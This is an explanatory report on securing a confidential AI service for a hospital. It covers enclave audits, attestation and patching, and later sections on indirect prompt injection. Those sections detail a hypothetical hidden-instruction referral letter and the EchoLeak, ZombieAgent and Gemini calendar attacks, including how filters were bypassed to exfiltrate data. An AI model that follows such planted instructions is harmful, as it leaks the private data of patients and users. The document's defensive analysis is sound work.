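In nearly all of these cases, the client would have seen a valid report. For example, Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the CVM read its start-up settings from a file after the measurement, so an insider could edit the file without changing the hash. It concludes that an enclave must either measure everything it loads or treat it as hostile. It also recommends negative testing, in which developers deliberately supply bad input or make components misbehave. The software company can do this with little effort by starting its CVM with altered settings, a fake GPU report and an outdated firmware version in turn, and checking that it refuses each one.

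Meta only partly repaired the other two high-severity faults. One was that clients could not confirm that a CPU belonged to Meta. Meta now publishes a list of its CPUs, but this doesn't prove that nobody tampered with them earlier. The other was that outsiders could not rebuild the CVM image from its source code.

Hess and colleagues describe how one engineer could have exploited the second fault. The bootloader, which Meta compiled by hand, checks the files it starts against 32-byte hashes. The engineer could have replaced it with a version that checks only the first 4 bytes but behaves normally in tests. Since 4 bytes have only about 4.3 billion possible values, the engineer could then have kept changing a malicious file until the first 4 bytes of its hash matched, and started a CVM that passed attestation and gave the engineer full access. Meta has since automated its builds and records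 where every binary comes from, but the image was still not fully reproducible when the auditors checked the repairs.

Meta left eight findings unresolved, all rated low or informational. In one, the published hash for private files such as model weights did not cover the file names. An insider could rename files so that the server loaded one that reviewers had ignored. Meta replied that these files can't contain code that runs in the CVM. A company can avoid the problem by packing the files into one archive and hashing that.

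Another unresolved finding was a leak through the tokenizer's memory accesses. The auditors rated it informational and did not test whether it was exploitable. The TDXRay attack later recovered prompts from this type of leak on Intel CPUs. A hospital that reads an audit should also ask about low-rated findings, especially those that nobody tested.

Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute in 2025. The most notable findings were a timing leak that might identify users under certain conditions, ways to overload parts of the service, and a gap in the protocol for encrypted sessions. All had low ratings for exploitability or overall risk. Google said it was fixing the overload problems and designing a fix for the protocol, and that traffic from many users already hid the timing signal.

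NCC Group also looked at what happens when a program crashes. Operating systems can save a copy of the program's memory for debugging, which in this case would include users' data. Google had turned this off for the three programs it says handle raw user data, and crashed each one in front of the auditors to show this. Developers could still read the programs' error messages. Google said its logging system strips all variable text from messages wherever the code handles user data, but conceded that this step could have bugs. The hospital should ask the software company for a similar demonstration with a made-up note.

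The audit confirms strong protection against a rogue Google employee but not against Google itself. A central Google system determines which servers count as genuine, so the company could approve a modified one.

*Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple limits the damage from bugs in its service on Google's servers, though this is Apple's own account, not an auditor's. A separate process first reads data from the network, so a bug there doesn't immediately expose the rest of the system. Apple frequently restarts the inference software that users share, which cuts off an intruder who has got into it. It keeps the attested keys in another CVM that receives no input from outside. Of these measures, the restarts would be the easiest for the software company to copy, but it would need to restart its servers in turn because reloading a large model takes time.

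### A small enclave and a guarded key

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, recommends designing the enclave as a generic loader that receives encrypted weights and user data, runs the model and returns the output. The loader contains no secrets, so anyone can inspect it. Changing the model doesn't require changing the loader, so the loader needs fewer reviews.

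The paper recommends starting from an empty container image and adding only the libraries that the loader needs. Meta similarly removed nonessential services from its CVM, limited the extra kernel modules to the GPU drivers and cut unneeded dependencies from vLLM. It chose a file format for model weights that can't contain code. The hospital's service could also leave out web pages, administration tools and support for other model types.

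A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. The program, the container and the final enclave image must all be reproducible. The software company can publish its source code or show it to an auditor, who rebuilds the image and compares its hash with the one in the attestation report. If the hashes match, the hospital knows that the code the auditor read is the code that handles its notes. Where builds are not reproducible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using tools that compare the compiled program with the source, or a prebuilt program that outsiders have checked. Both require more trust in whoever did the checking.

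A compromised compiler can insert malicious code into a program whose source code looks clean. Independent rebuilds detect this only if the second builder doesn't use the same compromised compiler.

To release the weights, the enclave generates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in its attestation report. The key service checks the report, encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it back. Only the attested enclave can decrypt it. The main decision is where the key service runs:

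- **At the cloud provider.** This is the easiest to set up, and the service may already support attestation. But the provider, or anyone who takes over the company's administrator account, could change the rules and decrypt the weights.
- **On the software company's own machines.** The operator then can't change the rules, but the company has to protect the keys and verify attestation reports correctly, which is difficult.
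- **Inside an enclave.** The key never leaves protected hardware. This suits the most dangerous models, but some enclaves have no permanent storage, so keeping the key through a restart is complicated.

For the hospital's service, the second option makes the most sense because the operator is the main adversary. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. That way, once the model is loaded, stealing the company's passwords is not enough to get the key.

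Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that on common Kubernetes setups an administrator can open a command line inside a CVM and read its data with full rights. Their system measures the individual application and releases secrets only to it. It also removes the memory-copying functions from the CVM's kernel. On an NVIDIA H200 running an 8-billion-parameter model, they measured no slowdown compared with an ordinary CVM. If the service doesn't need remote commands, disabling them in the measured image is simpler.

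### Debug modes, outgoing connections and logs

The key service and the hospital's client should refuse any CVM in debug mode and any GPU in developer mode, even for short tests. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if an enclave in debug mode can decrypt the weights, someone outside it probably can too.

According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, a GPU in developer mode already has the ready mark, which it should normally get only after attestation. A start-up script that checks only this mark would send patient notes to that GPU, even though the GPU would fail attestation. The script should set the mark itself after attestation succeeds, and never treat an existing mark as proof that the GPU passed.

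Limiting outgoing connections makes it harder for an intruder to get the notes out. Meta removed the CVM's network interfaces and routes all traffic through a few controlled channels. The software company can allow connections only to the key service, the sources of attestation data and a few destinations for logs. If the web front end only answers requests, the company can block all other outgoing connections.

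This doesn't stop an intruder who controls the inference server, because the server must still reply to customers. The intruder could log in as an ordinary customer and have the server add another hospital's notes to the reply. Hess and colleagues warn that a container doesn't protect users from each other once an attacker controls the application inside it. Giving each hospital its own server process, or its own CVM, limits a break-in to one hospital's notes. Separate CVMs need separate GPUs, so they are expensive for a model that fills eight GPUs.

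Logs can leak patient notes even without an attacker, since error messages typically include the input that caused the error. Blocking known sensitive words doesn't work well because notes contain unpredictable text. Meta instead lets logs leave the CVM only if they match approved patterns, which are built into the measured image. For example, the hospital's service could export "request failed, error 17" and the time, but never the request. Adding a pattern requires a code change and a review.

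### Patching without losing trust

Every patch changes the measurement, so the hospital's client has to decide which new measurements to accept.

| The client accepts | When a patch arrives | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed hash | The client rejects the patched server until someone updates the client | The service stops, or the company delays the patch |
| Any build the software company has signed | The client accepts it immediately | The company, or a thief with its signing key, can run a malicious build |
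| Any build in a public log that has not expired or been revoked | The client accepts it once the log lists it | A malicious build can run until someone examines it |

Meta uses the third approach. Cloudflare keeps a log of the hashes of Meta's builds, and WhatsApp rejects any server whose build is not in it. Meta therefore can't run a special build for one person without leaving a trace in the log. But the log's entries are not cryptographically linked, so Meta and Cloudflare could rewrite its history if they worked together. Hess and colleagues recommended including the hash of each entry in the next one.

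Accepting several builds lets an attacker run an old one with a known vulnerability. Meta limits this with expiry dates and a revocation list. It releases new base images weekly, and the auditors reported that old ones expired after three weeks. It publishes the revocation list every three hours, and each copy is valid for 24 hours. Because the server supplies the list to the client, a dishonest operator could keep using an old list until it expires, so a revoked build could stay in use for up to 24 hours instead of three weeks. A shorter validity period would reduce this time, but then a shorter outage at the log provider would be enough to stop the service.

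The key service needs the same rule. Otherwise an attacker could start an old, vulnerable enclave, let it fetch the key to the weights, and exploit the bug to steal them.

For the hospital, a public log may be more than is necessary. The software company could send each build to an auditor chosen by the hospital, who rebuilds it and signs its hash. The client would then accept only hashes signed by both the company and the auditor. An update would go as follows:

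1. The company's automated system builds the patched image. A second person, from a separate security team, approves the change.
2. The auditor rebuilds the image, reviews the differences from the last version and signs the hash.
3. The key service and the hospital's client add the new hash to their lists.
4. The company starts new CVMs, sends new notes to them and lets the old ones finish their work.
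5. The company shuts down the old CVMs, and both lists remove the old hash.

Separating the operating system from the application makes step 2 faster. Meta builds and measures them independently, so a fix to the inference server doesn't require a new review of the whole system.

If attackers are already using a flaw, even a day's review may be too long. The contract can allow the company to deploy an emergency build with only its own signature, as long as the auditor reviews it within, say, three days. If the auditor doesn't sign by then, the client rejects the build. This exposes the hospital to a dishonest software company for three days, so a hospital that can't accept that risk should stop sending notes until the review is done.

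Vendors also share some fixes under embargo, on condition that nobody publishes them yet. Meta applies these fixes immediately but delays releasing the affected files, typically for up to 90 days. Outsiders can see the new hash in the log but can't examine the corresponding build. Hess and colleagues suggest that Meta have an independent reviewer examine such changes and publish the result. The hospital can ask for the same review and have its auditor sign the vendor's confidentiality terms in advance.

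Companies also sometimes leave out a patch on purpose. Meta kept a version of OpenSSL with a known low-severity flaw because the newest version was much slower and Meta saw no realistic attack. Trail of Bits advised Meta to keep watching for OpenSSL flaws that leak information to the host, since these matter more in a CVM than on an ordinary server. The software company should give the hospital a list of the known flaws it has decided not to fix and why, and update the list with every build.

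## Containing prompt injection in a confidential AI service

Even a service with no unpatched flaws can leak patient notes, because a language model may follow instructions in any text it reads. Prompt injection exploits this. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instructions in a document, email or web page that somebody else passes to the model. The indirect form concerns the hospital most, because its doctors give the service many documents that outsiders wrote.

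An enclave cannot stop prompt injection because it protects against the host, and this attack does not come through the host. The malicious text arrives over the same encrypted connection as any other note, the attested model processes it as designed, and the result leaves by a route the service normally uses. Forough and colleagues attribute the problem to the way AI agents work. An agent is a model that plans steps and calls other programs (its tools). Ordinary software handles data according to fixed code, but an agent decides its next step from the text it has just read, so anyone who controls part of that text can influence the decision. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) adds that developers cannot check natural language as strictly as structured input, because it has no fixed format.

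### A referral letter with hidden instructions

Suppose the software company gives its assistant a tool for sending messages, so it can ask other clinics for missing test results. A doctor at the hospital asks for a summary of a referral letter. The letter contains an instruction for the assistant to send the patient's record to an address that looks like a clinic's. The instruction is in white text on a white background, so the doctor can't see it, but the text-extraction software picks it up.

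| Step | What the hardware guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's client checks the attestation reports and sends the letter | The letter goes to the attested software | Who wrote the letter |
| The server combines the letter with the doctor's request and the patient's record | The host cannot read them in memory | Whether the model treats the letter as information or as instructions |
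| The GPU runs the model, which calls the message tool | The operator cannot alter the computation | Whether the doctor wanted the call |
| The server sends the record over an encrypted connection | The operator cannot take the connection's keys from memory | Who receives the record |
| The doctor gets a normal summary and the client repeats the attestation | The CVM started from the approved software | What that software has just sent |

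Every attestation check correctly passes because nobody changed the software. The message leaves from the rented server, so the hospital's network monitoring doesn't see it either.

The attacker could be the hosting operator, which can send the hospital a letter like anyone else. Text hidden in the letter could ask for a long summary if the record mentions HIV and a short one otherwise. The operator could learn the answer from the length of the reply, without needing the message tool. A hospital that fears this has a stronger reason to pad every summary to a fixed number of tokens.

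### What confidential computing covers for agents

In their May 2026 survey, Forough and colleagues sort the attackers an agent may face into four classes and list what confidential computing can do against each.

| Attacker | What it can provide | What it does not provide |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who plants text | Confidentiality for data that stay in the enclave | Resistance to malicious content, or a block on harmful plans that the software carries out faithfully |
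| Another customer on the same machine | Better isolation than an ordinary virtual machine | Immunity to side channels |
| Operator | Confidential inputs, weights and memory; unaltered code | Availability, truthful outside services, protection of data that have left the enclave |
| Compromised agent working with others | Proof of identity, authenticated messages | Honesty of an agent that has proved its identity |

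The survey also excludes models that someone poisoned before the enclave measured them, since these pass attestation too.

Tool-call integrity, one of the survey's security goals, means that the operator can't alter a tool call and that calls go out only under the intended policy. The call in the referral-letter example is unaltered, so meeting this goal helps the hospital only if the policy forbids that call. Two of the seven systems that the survey compares directly address this goal. One of them, AttestMCP, lets an agent verify the identity of a tool's server, but a genuine message service will still deliver the attacker's message.

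When agents pass work to other agents, attestation can show which code ran at each stage, but Forough and colleagues know of no standard mechanism to prove that the final action stayed within what the user originally authorized.

### Attacks on deployed assistants

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. According to Reddy and Gujral, it worked as follows:

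1. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions worded as a normal business request, so Microsoft's injection detector let it through.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot about internal matters, Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential files. It followed the instructions and put confidential data into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removed outside links from answers, but its filter missed the notation that this one used.
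3. The address was that of an image, which the employee's software loaded automatically, so nobody had to click on anything.
4. The software accepted images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it was given, and it passed the data on to the attacker's server.

The security company Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which deployed a fix in May. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, became public on 11 June. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10 and NVD rated it 7.5. The attack worked even though Copilot could not send emails by itself, so removing the message tool would not be enough to protect the hospital.

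Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes ZombieAgent, a later attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT that got around a rule about web addresses. In an earlier attack, ShadowLeak, ChatGPT added private data from a user's inbox to a web address and opened it. OpenAI responded by prohibiting ChatGPT from modifying addresses. Zvika Babo of the security company Radware then wrote an email that contained a ready-made address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT could spell out private data by opening these addresses in order, without changing any of them. Babo reported the attack in September 2025. OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, and Radware published it on 8 January 2026.

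With one address for each of 26 letters, ten digits and a space, each address opened reveals about 5.2 bits, and nine of them reveal a Social Security number. A policy therefore has to limit how many calls the assistant makes as well as what each call contains.

In another 2026 case, instructions in a meeting invitation made Google's Gemini write a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event, according to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026). In many companies the attacker could read that event, so the attack needed no web address. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

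Security researchers discovered all of these attacks, but *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing their own tools.

### How often injections succeed

Prompt injection succeeds far more often when the attacker can revise the text after a failure. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models on 1,024 tasks. Injections in their original wording succeeded on 0.49 to 4 percent of the tasks. With up to 64 attempts per task, success rose to at least 31 percent for every model.

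In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 16 AI agents share notes and make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. In one scenario, the model under attack books a tutoring session, and the booking system's reply contains an instruction to record someone's blood pressure. An attack counted as successful only if the model made the call the attacker wanted, with practically exact details.

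| Model attacked | Test | Share of cases in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Kurakin and colleagues | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Kurakin and colleagues | 90% |
| Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kurakin and colleagues | 99% each |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | *BrowseSafe++* | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | *BrowseSafe++* | 65% |
| Five other models | *BrowseSafe++* | 79 to 95% |

Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defences that Google adds around its Gemini models, and their attack goals were harmless, so the models were less likely to refuse. In a smaller test against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's defences on, a variant of the attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

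The three models in the third row are open-weight. A software company that runs its own model on rented GPUs will often choose one of these. An attacker can download the same model and refine a letter in private before sending it to the hospital. If the company publishes the model's name or hash so that customers can verify it, the attacker knows which model to practise on.

A good score can also become outdated. Within 150 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack that three older Gemini models devised, but when Gemini 4 Argon itself devised the attacks, they succeeded in 13 percent of the scenarios. Scores against attacks by people can become outdated too. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts and successfully attacked all 13 models. Kurakin and colleagues note that attacks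 from this competition now succeed less than 1 percent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, but their own attack still succeeded on Gemini.

OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol had a robustness of 97.13 percent against indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If this means that 2.87 percent of attacks succeed and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 24 letters has a better than even chance that at least one works. The hospital should therefore plan for an injection to succeed at some point and limit what a successful one can do.

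### Secrets in ordinary answers

A model can also reveal secrets without any hidden text. A user can ask it for the instructions that the software company places before each prompt, and a model fine-tuned on patient notes may repeat parts of them. The enclave protects these secrets in memory, but the user can decrypt any that appear in the answer. The company should offer a model fine-tuned on one hospital's archive only to that hospital.

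Someone can also copy the model's behaviour through distillation, which means collecting its answers and training another model to imitate them. This doesn't require the weights, so the operator could do it with an ordinary customer account. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in November 2026 OpenAI announced stronger protections against unauthorized distillation of its GPT-6.2 models.

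A rate limit generous enough for a hospital would barely delay a thief. Suppose a useful copy needs 100,000 summaries. A limit that lets a hospital send four notes per second would let a thief collect that many in about seven hours. The software company gets more protection from accepting only customers whose identity it has checked.

### Monitoring a service that hides its conversations

A provider that can read conversations can look for injections and for customers who are copying the model. A confidential service gives this up in exchange for privacy. Deployed services have made different choices:

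- Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was available only to customers who allowed the company to keep their data for 30 days, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Stored conversations let a provider investigate an attack afterwards, but they are also a copy that someone could steal or a court could demand.
- Meta's WhatsApp service, with its filtered logs, lets staff count errors but not read the message that caused one.

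For the hospital, the software company can run a detector inside the enclave that checks each incoming letter and tool call. The company receives only a code and a count, such as "suspected injection, 3 today". The enclave encrypts the full record, including the letter, with the hospital's key. The hospital's security staff, who are already entitled to read its patients' notes, can investigate and, if necessary, send the company a copy without the patient's details.

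The company can then improve its detector using only made-up letters and the few real ones the hospital releases. The detector will miss some attacks, as Microsoft's did with EchoLeak. Distillation is easier to catch while preserving confidentiality, because the company can learn a lot from the number of requests per account without anyone reading the requests.

### Limiting what an injected assistant can do

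The most reliable measure is to give the assistant fewer tools and less data. If it can only write summaries, hidden text can't make it send a message. If the server loads one patient's record per session and clears it afterwards, a successful injection exposes that record instead of a whole ward's. The program that displays the summary should show it as plain text, without links or images, which would have blocked the way EchoLeak sent data out.

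Restricting the assistant's tools would not stop an injected letter from making it leave an allergy out of a summary. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, attackers found it much easier to change a model's answer than to make the model change something in an application. They succeeded in 41 percent of the answer tasks and 8 percent of the application tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, and in 81 and 29 percent with GPT-5.5. The doctor therefore needs to see the original letter beside the summary. The hospital can also convert each letter to an image and send the service only the text read back from it, which removes white-on-white text. Doing the conversion at the hospital keeps image-processing software, with its own bugs, out of the enclave.

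If the assistant needs the message tool, the software company should control where data may go. One approach labels each piece of data with its source and stops text from untrusted sources from choosing the recipient of a message. Kurakin and colleagues name two designs that apply such security principles to agents, CaMeL and FIDES, but did not test them. A simple version for the hospital would have these rules:

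- Recipients come from a directory that hospital staff maintain, never from a letter.
- The message is a form with a patient number and a test name from a fixed list, with no free text.
- The assistant may send one message per letter.

The form limits what leaks if the attacker is in the directory, for example after breaking into a referring clinic's mailbox. With a list of 200 tests, the model's choice of test reveals less than 8 bits. The patient number must come from the server, not the model, because the model could use it to encode more information.

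Separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt is a weaker measure. Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside content with special labels and telling the model not to follow instructions inside them, but the model can still ignore the labels. Google combines several measures for Gemini 2.5, including injection detectors, removal of suspicious links and user confirmation, but does not give a separate success rate for each.

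Human confirmation works only if the person sees what will happen. In the Gemini calendar attack, the user received a harmless reply while the data went elsewhere. The policy software, not the model, should produce the confirmation screen and show the real recipient and the complete message. A doctor who must approve dozens of messages a day will soon stop reading them, so the hospital should reserve confirmation for unusual ones.

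### Policy checks inside the enclave

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that enforces such rules inside a CVM with an H100 GPU. Whenever an agent calls a tool, a policy engine outside the agent intercepts the call. It checks the tool, its arguments and the number of earlier calls against the user's rules, then forwards the call or returns an error.

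The researchers tested five types of attack on the open model GPT OSS 120B, including an instruction to buy every guitar twice. Without the policy, the attacks succeeded 90 to 100 percent of the time. With it, none succeeded, although for one type, which raises the amount of a money transfer, the policy only asks the user to confirm. That attack fails only if the user notices the wrong amount. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for an average model request.

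The policy only partly restored the service. The model made the correct tool call in 99 percent of normal tests, 71 percent with the malicious text present and 81 percent with the policy added. For a small DeepSeek model, the figures were 76, 18 and 27 percent, so an attacker who can't steal notes may still be able to disrupt the hospital's work.

The researchers also knew the attacks when they wrote the policies, which the hospital won't. Omega's design puts the policy engine at a higher hardware privilege level than the agents, but the tested prototype lacked this separation. Without it, a bug that let an attacker run code in the inference server might also let them disable the policy. The software company can reduce this risk by placing the policy engine and the message tool's password in a second, small CVM without a GPU. The inference server could then request that a message be sent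 but not send one itself.

Attestation is useful here because it can prove to the hospital which policy is in force. Without it, the hospital would have to take the software company's word that the rules exist, and the operator could start a version without them. If the hospital's auditor already approves the hash of each build, the policy needs two additions:

- The enclave measures the rules as well as the policy engine's code, and the hospital's client rejects any rules that the auditor has not approved.
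- With each summary, the enclave returns a signed record of the tool calls that the assistant attempted and the engine's decision on each.

Omega similarly measures the agent, the model and the policy, and binds them to each request and its result in a signed report. Measuring the platform, the model and the agent took about 25 seconds in total, but the server can reuse most of that work, and each further request adds about 0.2 seconds. Bodea and colleagues used a proof program to show that, under their attestation protocol, a valid report means a genuine Omega system computed the result with the stated model and policy, assuming that the CPU's and GPU's own attestation works. The proof does not cover whether the policy is good, and anyone who can forge the CPU's report can claim to run any policy.

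*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) extends the idea from the software to its behaviour. It proposes a system for supercomputers in which a central service repeatedly requests evidence of what each agent has done, compares it with signed limits and stops agents that exceed them. This can contain an agent that has already been hijacked. But an agent can send a patient's record in a moment, so the hospital needs the policy check to happen before the message leaves the enclave.
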